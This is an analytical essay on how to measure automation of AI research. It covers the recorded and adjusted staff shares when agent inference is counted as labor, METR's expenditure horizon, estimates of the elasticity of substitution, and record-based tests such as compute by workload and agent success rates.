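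As at Meta, developers at Microsoft and Salesforce wasted tokens because their employers treated AI use as a target, Gergely writes in *The Pulse*. Amazon staff ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing the Financial Times. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that by July companies had dropped such tracking and an Amazon senior vice-president had asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI." Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months. Buntz reports that the company then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, less than the median OpenAI researcher used in three days in August.

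None of these reports concerns OpenAI's researchers. A few people who inflate their use would barely affect a median, but they could noticeably raise a total or an average. A lab that rewards token use could therefore report a large increase in agent spending with little change in who does the research.

Counting the agents' output instead of their tokens can also misstate the value of their work. Quartz cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which found that coding agents increased the amount of code written by 741% but the number of software releases by only 20%. Pricing the additional code at a programmer's hourly rate would assign value to much work that never reached a user.

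Agent-hours look more like labor because people are paid by the hour. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. At $150 an hour, that agent time would be worth $930,000 a year per researcher, more than six times the list-price value of the median researcher's use. The comparison is loose because one number is an average and the other a median, but a bigger problem is what the hours count. Tunguz points out that an agent can work for 24 hours while a person works for eight. An agent that runs all day therefore counts as three workdays, even if it spends most of the night waiting for a training run or repeating a failed attempt. A faster model would finish the same job in fewer agent-hours, so agents could improve and appear to do less labor.

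Finding the wage value requires estimating how long a person would have needed to do the job. If the agents' work saves a researcher two hours a day, at $150 an hour that work is worth $75,000 a year, whether it took the agents five minutes or all night. This estimate is uncertain too, especially for jobs that nobody would have done by hand. A researcher who asks for a chart because it costs 30 cents might never have spent two hours drawing it, so the wage for those two hours would overstate what the company saved.

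### What the same money buys from agents and people

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing how much improvement a given sum buys when a company spends it on people and when it spends it on agents, which avoids counting tokens or hours. Agents tend to find the easy improvements cheaply and then get stuck, while people keep making progress. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both buy the same improvement. Agents are the better purchase below that budget and people above it.

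METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and used a language model to estimate the hours behind other entries. It concluded that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

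METR then gave six models up to about $10,000 each, including the cost of chips for experiments, and let them work on the March 2026 record without human help. After retesting, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 had cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no improvement beyond random variation. The expenditure horizons were $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the two oldest models.

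At METR's rate, people would have charged $3,750 for Opus 4.8's 1.5% speedup, much less than the $10,000 spent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that speedup, because some of the changes worked only under the contest's exact conditions, which lowers the value to $2,250. Measuring the work by tokens would have given a very different impression, because GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly small adjustments to the same few settings.

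The $10,000 also covers the agent's experiments as well as the inference that ran the agent. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so inference came to perhaps $1,000 to $3,000. METR thinks its setup was wasteful because each agent had 32 chips available at all times. The estimate for people includes only their labor. Including chips would not have changed the comparison much, because the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them across all their records.

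The cost of human work has a much larger effect. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR based its estimate of this cost largely on what two people remembered about six records. The estimate omits most of the background reading and discussion that led to those records, so the true horizons could be higher than METR's figures.

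The test also covered agents working alone, whereas researchers at AI companies steer their agents and discard bad ideas early. A person and an agent together might achieve more per dollar than either would separately. The models have also improved since July. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described fast progress by public models in the abilities that matter for AI research.

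The expenditure horizon depends on agents running out of improvements sooner than people do. With enough progress, agents would be the better purchase at every budget, so the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon to report. METR notes that if this held throughout frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research. An analyst could then value agents the way METR now values people, by the price of each 1% improvement.

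## Recalculating the staff share with agents counted as labor

Once an analyst knows what a company's agents cost to run, moving that amount from compute to labor takes only arithmetic. Let S be the cost of research staff, E experiment compute and A agent inference, all at the company's own cost for the same year. The accounts put the agents with the rest of the compute:

recorded staff share = S ÷ (S + E + A)

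The adjusted staff share puts them with the staff:

adjusted staff share = (S + A) ÷ (S + E + A)

Both formulas divide by the same total, so the adjusted share exceeds the recorded share by A ÷ (S + E + A), the fraction of the budget spent on agents. A company that published both shares would provide the figure Cunningham and colleagues could not find. Dividing the recorded share by the adjusted share gives S ÷ (S + A), the portion of labor spending that goes to people.

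The recorded share rises when staff cost grows by a larger percentage than total compute, E + A. The adjusted share rises when labor spending, S + A, grows by a larger percentage than experiment compute. One more dollar therefore has these effects:

| One more dollar for | Recorded share | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Rises | Rises |
| Experiments | Falls | Falls |
| Agents | Falls | Rises |

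A dollar spent on agents lowers the recorded share by the same amount as a dollar spent on experiments. In a typical lab, agent spending changes the adjusted share more than the recorded share. If a company spends $100 million on staff and $300 million on experiments, spending another $5.4 million on agents raises the adjusted share by one percentage point, while it takes almost $17 million to lower the recorded share by that much.

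### Five ways the budget can change

Take that company as the base and suppose its staff cost stays at $100 million the next year. The table is in millions of dollars.

| Case | S | E | A | Recorded share | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 100 | 300 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1. Larger experiments | 100 | 400 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2. Agents, same experiments | 100 | 300 | 100 | 20% | 40% |
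| 3. Agents that launch more experiments | 100 | 350 | 50 | 20% | 30% |
| 4. As much agent work as in case 2, at a twentieth of the cost | 100 | 300 | 5 | 24.7% | 25.9% |
| 5. Cheap agents and better-chosen experiments | 100 | 270 | 5 | 26.7% | 28% |

The accounts in cases 1 to 3 all show $100 million for staff and $400 million for compute, just as the two ten-person teams had identical accounts. These cases don't cover every possibility, because the company may also have cut its experiments. If it halved its spending on them to $150 million and spent $250 million on agents, it would report the same two amounts, but its adjusted share would be 70%.

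The adjusted share can stay flat or fall as a lab uses more agents. In case 3, each dollar of agent work brings one dollar of additional experiments. If it brought three, the company might spend $25 million on agents and $375 million on experiments, and the adjusted share would stay at 25%. If it brought more than three, the share would fall. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, most runs used roughly $2.30 to $9 of experiments for each dollar of inference. At those ratios, a lab's adjusted share could rise or fall as it added agents, so a falling share doesn't prove that the lab runs few of them.

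The adjusted share also depends on the price the analyst puts on A. Suppose the company in case 3 charges customers twice its costs, and the analyst values agent inference at its list price of $100 million instead of its cost of $50 million. Subtracting $100 million from the $400 million of compute leaves $300 million for experiments. These are the same numbers as in case 2, and the adjusted share is 40% instead of 30%.

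Case 4 is the hardest to notice. The agents do as much work as in case 2, but the recorded share falls by only 0.3 points, which a 1.7% pay rise would cancel. Even the adjusted share rises by less than a point, because it measures the company's spending on agent work, not the amount of work.

In case 5 the recorded staff share goes up. Labor can replace some experiments, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, because researchers can design them more carefully and try ideas at a small scale first. If agents help with this and the company spends 10% less on experiments, its staff cost becomes a larger part of a smaller budget. A reader of the accounts might conclude that the lab relies more on people than before. But a lab that learns more from each experiment may decide to run more of them, in which case the budget would look more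 like case 3.

### When the company cuts staff, hires or raises pay

Staff cost rarely stays the same for a year, so the next table starts from the same base and lets staff cost change. Figures are again in millions of dollars.

| Change from the base year | S | E | A | Recorded share | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replace a fifth of the staff at the same cost | 80 | 300 | 20 | 20% | 25% |
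| Agents replace a fifth of the staff at a quarter of the cost | 80 | 300 | 5 | 20.8% | 22.1% |
| The same, and the savings go to experiments | 80 | 315 | 5 | 20% | 21.3% |
| The company hires as agents spread | 125 | 325 | 50 | 25% | 35% |
| Pay rises by a fifth as agents spread | 120 | 300 | 60 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Pay rises by a fifth and there are no agents | 120 | 300 | 0 | 28.6% | 28.6% |

Replacing people with agents, the plainest form of automation, never raises the adjusted share in this table. If the agents cost as much as the people they replace, the share stays the same. If they cost less, it falls, because the company spends less on staff and agents combined. A higher adjusted share means that a company has shifted spending from experiments to thinking, whether people or agents do that thinking. To find out whether agents have displaced people, an analyst has to look at S ÷ (S +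 A) and at headcount.

Hiring can completely hide agents in the reported staff share. If the company adds $25 million of staff, $25 million of experiments and $50 million of agents, the reported share stays at 25%. A pay rise can also hide agents. Without any agents, the pay rise lifts both the reported share and the share that counts agents as labor by 3.6 points, even though everyone does the same job.

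An analyst who knows the headcount can remove the effect of pay by valuing staff at the base year's pay. For the company that raised pay as agents spread, this gives a recorded share of 21.7% and an adjusted share of 34.8%. Compute needs a similar but harder correction, because chip and token prices also change. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages don't.

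### Why people can become more valuable first

Higher pay and more hiring can themselves result from automation. A model of AI research explains how. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to the result. Agents can do a fraction α of them, and people can do any of them. Extra effort on one task only partly makes up for a shortage of effort on another. If the company divides its people and agents among the tasks as well as it can, its research output is:

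R = [α^(1/θ) × X^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−α)^(1/θ) × L^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Here L is the number of researchers, and X is the labor the agents supply, measured in researchers. θ describes how easily effort on one task replaces effort on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, and any value below 1 means that neglected tasks limit total output. The formula applies when agents can do at most X ÷ (L + X) of the tasks. Above that share, people start helping with the agents' tasks, and output is L + X.

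The next table puts some numbers into the formula. One unit of output is what a researcher produces without agents.

| Tasks agents can do | Agent labor per researcher | Output per researcher | Value of one more researcher | People's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Half | 2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 61% |
| Half | 10 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 81% |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |

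When the company gets five times as much agent labor but agents can still do only half of the tasks, another researcher becomes about twice as valuable, because the half that only researchers can do now limits output. Even unlimited agent labor couldn't raise output above 5.9 times what the researchers would produce alone, so the company has good reason to hire more researchers and pay them more. Once agents can do nine tenths of the tasks, output more than doubles again and the value of another researcher falls almost to its original level.

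If spending followed value, the last column would equal S ÷ (S + A). That share rises from 61% to 81% while agents do five times as much work, so even the ratio that compares people directly with agents can move the wrong way for a time. Actual spending may differ greatly from value, especially when agents are cheap. The model also leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and a lab short of chips for experiments would gain less from either kind of labor.

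When research is almost fully automated, the shares may hardly move. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated most of its research but still depends on people for one activity, such as choosing the overall direction. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically, but if the people who do it cost $10 million in a budget of $400 million, the recorded staff share can't fall by more than 2.5 percentage points.

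### Labor or capital

Whether to count agent work as labor or capital depends on what the analyst wants to learn. An analyst who wants to know how much a lab depends on people should leave it in capital. If the base company replaced all its researchers with agents at the same cost, its recorded staff share would fall from 25% to zero, but its adjusted share would stay at 25%. The recorded share is therefore more useful to Chan and colleagues, who are concerned with human oversight.

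They also mention a network-adjusted version of their capital share, which measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labor anywhere in its supply chain. A lab without researchers would still depend on the people who make its chips and run its power plants, so it would be less automated on this measure than it appears in its own accounts.

The case for counting agents as labor comes from economists who study how thinking and experiments combine to produce better AI. Working out why an experiment failed is the same input to research whether a person or an agent does it, and the chips that run the next experiment are not a perfect substitute for it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an AI that can fully replace a researcher adds to the human workforce, while research compute remains a separate input. Tadepalli also separates the two.

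Economists often use spending to set the weight that these models give to cognitive labor, meaning thinking by people or machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the weight at 0.7 because staff make up about 70% of research spending in US National Science Foundation statistics. With that weight, doubling cognitive labor raises research effort by 62%. The essay notes that cognitive labor isn't the same as human labor, but finds no clear reason to lower the weight, since AI could also do things that organizations don't now pay for as labor.

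For an AI lab, the choice of share considerably changes the estimated effect of adding cognitive labor. In case 2, the recorded share gives a weight of 0.2, so doubling cognitive labor would raise research effort by 15%. With the adjusted share, the weight is 0.4 and the increase would be 32%.

Spending shares are reasonable weights only if companies spend sensibly. A company that minimizes its costs shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1%. If the company misjudges what agents can do, its spending shares instead reflect its beliefs about the agents' value.

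Their paper gives research inference its own share instead of counting it as labor or capital. They multiply this share by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents how much a more capable model is worth relative to more copies of the same one. This gives the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models. On their rough calibration, AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point added at least 15%. In case 2, where agents take 20% of the budget, a point adds 3% to 6%. Even with a multiplier of 0.3, agents would have to take up half the budget for a point to add 15%.

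For case 4 the same calculation gives less than half a percent, although the agents do as much work as in case 2. That figure may still be correct. A company that spends only $5 million on agents when they are so cheap presumably expects little from buying more, even if it would lose a lot by giving up those it has. Spending shares measure the value of adding a little more of an input, and they can badly understate the input's total contribution.

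### How misfiled inference distorts production estimates

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and companies respond to cheaper compute by spending a larger part of their budget on it. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and cheaper compute leaves a larger part for labor. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from this equation, which describes a company that minimizes its costs:

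ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

K is the quantity of research compute, H the number of staff, w their pay and r the price of compute. The 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. This equation gives σ = 2.58, so labor and compute look like strong substitutes. A second version accounts for the rising cost of experiments as the largest models grow, and gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This second estimate implies that additional labor is nearly useless without more experiments at close to full scale.

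If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a staff share of 25% falls to 10% under the estimate of σ = 2.58, but rises to 40% under the estimate of σ = 0 with no growth in the largest models. Cheaper chips could therefore lower the staff share a great deal without any automation, or raise it and hide the effect of automation.

Both estimates assume that AI supplied no research labor before 2025. That was probably accurate enough, since leaving out 2024, the most doubtful year, changes them only to 2.64 and −0.13. Assuming the same for 2025 and 2026 would cause much larger errors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

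To illustrate the error, suppose the true σ is 0.5 and the price of compute relative to wages halves. Suppose also that the company goes from no agents to $50 million of agent inference, and that a dollar buys as much labor from agents as from staff. Spending is in millions of dollars.

| | Base year | Later year, agents as labor | Later year, agents as compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 300 | 318 | 368 |
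| Labor spending | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Price of compute relative to wages | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quantity of compute ÷ quantity of labor | 3 | 4.24 | 7.36 |
| Estimated σ | | 0.5 | 1.3 |

With the agents in the wrong column, complements look like substitutes. For any two years of which the earlier had no agents, the estimate is:

estimated σ = true σ + [ln(1 + A ÷ E) + ln(1 + A ÷ S)] ÷ ln(growth in w ÷ r)

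The term with A ÷ E comes from counting agents as compute, and the term with A ÷ S comes from leaving them out of labor. In the example they add 0.2 and 0.6. The second term is larger because the company spends less on staff than on experiments, so the same $50 million is a larger fraction of staff spending. If agent inference had been the same fraction of the other two inputs in both years, the constant would have absorbed the error. If compute had become more expensive relative to wages as agents spread, the error would have made σ look too low instead.

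An update that followed Whitfill and Wu's method would avoid part of this error. They estimate the compute that went into each company's released models and assume that research used a third as much, rather than taking research compute from accounts. Their figure therefore excludes agent inference, but the agents would still be missing from labor, and that omission caused most of the error in the example.

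The difference between 0.5 and 1.3 matters because much of the debate about self-accelerating AI research depends on whether σ is above or below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's model, automated researchers could plausibly set off explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips if σ is above 1, but a shortage of experiments would almost certainly hold them back if it is below 1. Recording agents' inference as compute instead of labor could push the estimate of σ above 1 when correct accounting would put it below 1.

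The published estimates were fragile before agents became an issue. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, which is below 1, but not by a statistically clear margin. The estimates also assume that research always used a third as much compute as training. This is a particular problem for the version that gives −0.10 because, as the paper acknowledges, it amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed.

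### What a series of shares and prices cannot separate

Even if every dollar were filed correctly, it would be hard to tell automation from ordinary substitution between inputs. Automation is a form of biased technical change, a change in methods that favors one input over another. In 1978 Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that data on one economy's inputs, output and prices over time can't separate such a change from substitution. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, quote the 1978 conclusion that the same series could have come from a production process with any elasticity of substitution, given a suitable bias.

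The reason is visible in an equation that Grossman and Oberfield (2022) give in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*. Adapted to a lab, with b for the productivity of people relative to compute, it becomes:

compute spending ÷ staff spending is proportional to [(w ÷ r) ÷ b]^(σ−1)

The accounts and market prices supply everything except σ and b, and each year of data adds one equation but also a new unknown value of b. Suppose the staff share falls from 25% to 20% while compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. Two explanations fit these figures exactly. If b stayed the same, σ must be about 1.4, and the company bought more compute because it had become cheaper relative to wages. But if σ is 0.5, cheaper compute alone would have raised the staff share to 32%, so researchers must have become about 3.6 times as productive relative to compute, perhaps because agents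 were helping them.

Economists often get around this by assuming that b follows a steady trend. As Grossman and Oberfield put it, this assumes the problem away, because nobody can test the assumption without already knowing σ. The assumption would be especially poor for AI labs, where agents took over much of the coding within about two years. Stewart and Li tried a more flexible method on Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, but found several competing solutions that did not clearly separate the two effects.

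Economists can estimate σ from a change in prices that has nothing to do with technology. Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used differences in local wages between US factories to estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. They then used that estimate to calculate the bias of technical change, which lowered labor's share of the sector's income by about 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010.

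AI labs provide much less usable data, since there are few of them and they compete for the same researchers and chips. Whitfill and Wu also tried using local wages and got similar results, 2.77 and 0.13, but their data cover only four companies, and much of the variation comes from the growth of training compute over time. A lab could create its own variation by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this, though they acknowledge it would be expensive. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

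## Tests that separate automation from larger experiments

Spending shares and prices can't separate automation from ordinary substitution, but companies also keep records that aren't in dollars, such as job logs, headcounts, and lists of finished and failed tasks. An analyst can use these records to run six tests. The table shows the expected result of each test if agents took over existing work, if the company only ran larger experiments, and if the agents led it to run more experiments.

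| Test | Agents took over existing work | Larger experiments only | Agents led to more experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute by workload | Internal inference outgrows customer inference | Experiments and training grow most | Internal inference and experiments both outgrow customer inference |
| 2. Type of internal inference | Agent inference grows | Only experimental inference grows | Both grow |
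| 3. Number and size of experiments | Little change | More compute per experiment | More experiments per researcher |
| 4. People's work | Less coding, more checking | Same tasks, more attention to large runs | Less coding, more planning and checking, perhaps more hiring |
| 5. Agents' results | More finished jobs with less help | No change | More finished jobs with less help |
| 6. Same figures without price, pay and size effects | Agent work per researcher still grows | Experiment chip-hours per researcher still grow | Both still grow |

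### Compute by workload

The first test is the twelfth of the fourteen measures that Chan and colleagues propose. A company would count its compute in FLOP, the arithmetic operations its chips perform, and divide the total among pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference (mainly coding and research agents) and external deployment (serving customers).

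Chan and colleagues compare internal inference with customer inference because both tend to grow as a company grows. Suppose customers use 100 units of inference and employees use 10. If the company doubles, the figures should be about 200 and 20. If they are 200 and 60 instead, company growth explains 20 of the 60 units, and the other 40 need another explanation. Larger training runs don't affect the comparison, as long as the company excludes experimental inference from the internal figure.

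The ratio of internal to external inference can also change because of customers. If half of them leave, the ratio doubles even if research hasn't changed. If customer use grows sixfold, employees can give agents six times as much work without changing the ratio. Chan and colleagues warn that the division between internal and external inference may depend heavily on market conditions and investor demands. An analyst should therefore also compare internal inference with the number of researchers and with experiment compute, which depend less directly on sales.

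Efficiency gains can also mislead an analyst who compares the compute used by agents with the compute used for training. If engineers halve the computation per token, internal and customer inference both halve for the same amount of use. The ratio between them stays the same, but both shrink relative to training, so the company would appear to be using its agents less.

Measuring compute in FLOP also understates inference's share of the cost. To estimate training costs, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and a lower percentage in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. Suppose a company spends $300 million on training at 25% of peak speed and $100 million on internal inference at 10%. Inference then accounts for a quarter of the spending but only 12% of the operations. Chip-hours are a better unit for comparison with the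 staff share, because the company pays for the chips' time however fast they run.

### Agent inference and experimental inference

Internal inference can grow because agents do more work or because experiments use more inference. In most cases, when the company would still need the model's output even if employees did all their own work by hand, the inference is part of the experiment. Otherwise, the model is doing employees' work.

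| Use of the model | Would the company still need it? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes and debugs an evaluation | No, an engineer would write it | Agent |
| The model under evaluation answers the questions | Yes, its answers are the result | Experimental |
| A model writes synthetic text for training | Yes, the training run needs the text | Experimental |
| A model makes trial attempts in reinforcement learning | Yes, it learns from them | Experimental |
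| A model proposes thousands of programs in an automated search | Yes, the search consists of them | Experimental |
| An agent reads the logs of a failed run and explains the fault | No, a researcher would read them | Agent |

Reinforcement learning is easy to misclassify from logs. A model that practices repairing software reads files, writes commands and runs tests, just as an agent does when it repairs a real data pipeline. But the company uses the scores from the practice attempts to adjust the model and has no use for the repaired code. If a company later trains a model on records of its researchers' agents at work, the training counts as an experiment, but the original sessions are still agent inference because someone had to do that work anyway.

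Evaluations often need a second model to grade the answers. If that model reads 200 transcripts and summarizes them for a researcher who used to read them all, it does the researcher's work. If it scores two million attempts during a training run, it is part of the experiment, since nobody would have read them and the run can't continue without the scores.

Synthetic data is harder to classify, because Chan and colleagues include generating datasets in the design of experiments, alongside writing code. A company that followed their stages literally could count all of it as agents' work. It makes more sense to divide it, because an agent that decides what text to generate, writes the program that generates it and checks samples is doing a researcher's job, while the text itself is material for the experiment. Some companies may use models to write training examples that they used to pay people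 to write. This replaces labor, but if those people were contractors, their fees were never in the staff share. The analyst can leave the inference compute for these examples under experiments and note the amount separately.

In an automated program search, a model proposes programs, a computer tests them, and the best ones go back to the model as starting points for more. An engineer might propose thirty candidates by hand, but the method depends on trying thousands, so the inference that generates them is part of the experiment. If the proposals cost $2,000, the tests cost $8,000, and an agent used $40 of chip time to set up the search, only the $40 is agent inference.

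If an agent studies each result, works out what went wrong and chooses the next trial, as a researcher would, its reasoning between trials is agent inference and the trials are experiments. In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5 was somewhere between a researcher and a simple search program. It chose what to try next, but mostly made small adjustments that such a program could have made.

Because some cases will remain doubtful, the analyst should give a range. If a company spends $100 million on staff and $400 million on compute, and $20 million of the compute spending clearly went to agents while another $15 million may have, its adjusted staff share is between 24% and 27% of the total.

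Automatic sorting introduces its own errors. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to label the jobs that employees submit and another to label agent and chat logs. Suppose a company has $90 million of experimental inference and $10 million of agent inference, and its classifiers put 5% of each in the wrong group. The company will report $14 million of agent inference, of which $4.5 million is really experiments. If experimental inference then doubles and the agents do the same work as before, the reported figure rises to $18.5 million. Ordinary scaling would look like automation, so the company needs to check a sample by hand and correct for the errors.

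### More experiments or bigger ones

Once agent inference is out of the way, three numbers determine the rest:

experiment compute = researchers × experiments per researcher × compute per experiment

Suppose 200 researchers each run 50 experiments a year at an average of $30,000, for a total of $300 million. The next year, the same researchers spend $400 million. If they still ran 50 experiments each, the average cost rose to $40,000 and the company ran larger experiments. If they ran 100 each at $20,000, they set up twice as many experiments in the same working hours, so they must have had help. That help could have come from agents, better software or a good infrastructure team.

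The number of experiments depends on what the company counts as one. A researcher who tries ten settings of one design could record one experiment or ten. A job that crashes and restarts could count twice. Agents that run small trials to look for faults make this problem worse, because they raise the count even if the research is no further along.

The number of experiments per person also depends on who is counted. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's record number of experiments in August as a figure per researcher, while OpenAI describes it as one per active experimenter. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 of a lab's 200 researchers run ten experiments each, and then agents allow the other 100, who had never run any, to run four each. Experiments per researcher rise from five to seven, but experiments per active experimenter fall from ten to seven.

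A few very large runs can dominate the average cost of an experiment. One $50 million run among 10,000 experiments adds $5,000 to the average, so the median cost, excluding final training runs, is a better measure. A company with more chips may also run more experiments simply because its researchers wait less for machines. To reduce that effect, the analyst can look at teams whose chip allocation stayed about the same. If those teams also ran more experiments, shorter waits are a less likely explanation.

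### What people still do

Headcount seems an obvious test for automation. Chan and colleagues would count only researchers, excluding people who build products on top of existing models or work in business, legal or marketing. Otherwise, hiring in sales could hide a cut in research staff. They would also separate researchers by team and seniority, because agents that do the work of junior researchers could reduce junior hiring while the total number of researchers stays the same.

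The tasks people do are better evidence of automation than headcount, even a carefully measured one. Funding, the labor market or a change of strategy can raise or lower headcount without any automation, and partial automation can increase hiring.

Chan and colleagues propose time-tracking software that would use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would distinguish doing research, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting data, from working with AI, such as instructing agents and reviewing or debugging their output. A shift in researchers' time from doing research to working with AI would be strong evidence of automation. Larger experiments would more likely shift time toward preparing and monitoring large runs.

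Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, with 20 on coding, 10 on planning and 10 on analysis. Agents cut the coding to four hours but add four hours of checking, and the researcher spends the 12 hours saved on planning. Planning rises from 25% to 55% of the week, even though agents do none of it. OpenAI expects this kind of shift, in which the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. An analyst who looked only at the hours would see a lot of human planning and could miss that automating the coding had freed the time for it.

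Tracking software can't record someone thinking away from the screen, and it can't distinguish an hour of careful review from an hour of skimming. Researchers surveyed about how much time agents save them may leave out a task because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

Another proposed measure is the spread of performance among researchers, which could widen if some people use agents much better than others. Chan and colleagues list researchers' compute budgets as one possible proxy for performance. But budgets are a poor way to separate automation from larger experiments, which would increase the biggest budgets with or without agents.

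A list of what agents may do without approval is a more useful test. If they can start large training runs without it, the company has probably automated more than if a person must approve each one. But the list only covers formal rules, and a person who approves every request without reading it adds little. OpenAI said in a post covered by Fortune that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The statement gives little information about who does the work below those decisions.

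### Whether agents finish the work

A company can spend heavily on agents that fail. Success rates show how much finished work the spending produced:

finished jobs = agent spending ÷ cost per attempt × success rate

According to the newsletter Forward Future, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on its hardest and most open-ended coding problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a company needs an average of 3.8 attempts per finished job at a 26% success rate and 1.3 at 76%. With the same budget and cost per attempt, agents would finish almost three times as many jobs. A company could instead halve its spending on these jobs and still finish more of them. Automation would then increase while spending on agent inference fell, so the first two tests are not enough.

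Assuming equal chances is generous, because an agent that fails once on a hard problem will often fail again for the same reason. But larger experiments alone should not change the success rate on a fixed set of problems.

The tasks being compared need to stay the same from year to year. Suppose agents complete 80% of the tasks researchers give them, each of which would take a person about an hour. The next year they complete 90% of such tasks, and researchers start giving them eight-hour tasks too, of which they complete 60%. If half the tasks are of each kind, the overall rate falls to 75%, although the agents have improved and are doing much more. The company should report results separately by task length and type, or repeat a fixed set of old tasks with each new model.

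Minutes of human help per finished job would be more informative than the percentage of jobs in which a person intervened. OpenAI found that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, but that figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't distinguish a two-minute answer to an agent's question from three hours of rewriting. On an eight-hour job, the agent still does almost all of the labor if a person only answers the question, but about five hours of it if a person does the rewriting.

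The intervention rate might fall because the agents make fewer mistakes or because researchers have stopped checking their work. Chan and colleagues' record of defects helps distinguish the two. It shows whether a person reviewed each sampled piece of AI work and whether problems were found during review, before the work went into use, or afterward. If interventions fall while late defects rise, people are checking less, and some of the labor that agents seemed to save will go to repairs.

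### Prices, pay and company size

The last test repeats the earlier comparisons with price and size effects removed. Compute prices can rise, although analysts often assume they fall. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in 2026 that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years before, because better models had made its time more valuable. Denain and Wu's estimates mostly assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so even at one point in time the price is uncertain by a factor of two.

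Suppose a company spends $100 million on staff and $300 million on 150 million chip-hours, at $2 each. If the price rises to $2.67, the same hours cost $400 million and the staff share of spending falls from 25% to 20%. An analyst who counts chip-hours will see that the amount of compute did not change. If the company switches to faster chips, the analyst must weight each new chip-hour by how much faster the new chips do the same job.

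Economists face a similar problem when they measure AI across the economy. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) use AI capital's share of income and the change in its rental price as separate signs of how far AI has spread. They warn that cloud delivery distorts both, since national accounts may not treat the cloud capacity a business buys as capital. A lab that switches from its own chips to rented ones can create a similar false change in its figures.

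A new model can suddenly change the price of agents' work. Willison (2026) noticed that spending per researcher at OpenAI began to climb steeply in late July and guessed that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may come from a higher price per token rather than more work. Price is unlikely to explain all of it, because agents' working time also grew. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that this time rose from less than total human labor in June to 3.1 times as much by August. But a stronger model may also finish more per hour, so neither dollars nor hours accurately measure the increase in work done. The number of finished jobs, weighted by how long a person would need for each, is a closer measure.

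Valuing all staff at the same year's pay rates corrects for raises, but company size is harder to correct for. Dividing by the number of researchers works for agents, since each researcher can direct some, but a final training run doesn't have to grow with the research staff. If a lab doubles from 100 to 200 researchers and its final run still costs $200 million, compute spending on that run falls from $2 million to $1 million per researcher. Total compute spending per researcher could then fall even if every team runs larger experiments, so the per-researcher figures should exclude final runs here as well.

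### When agents cause the growth in experiments

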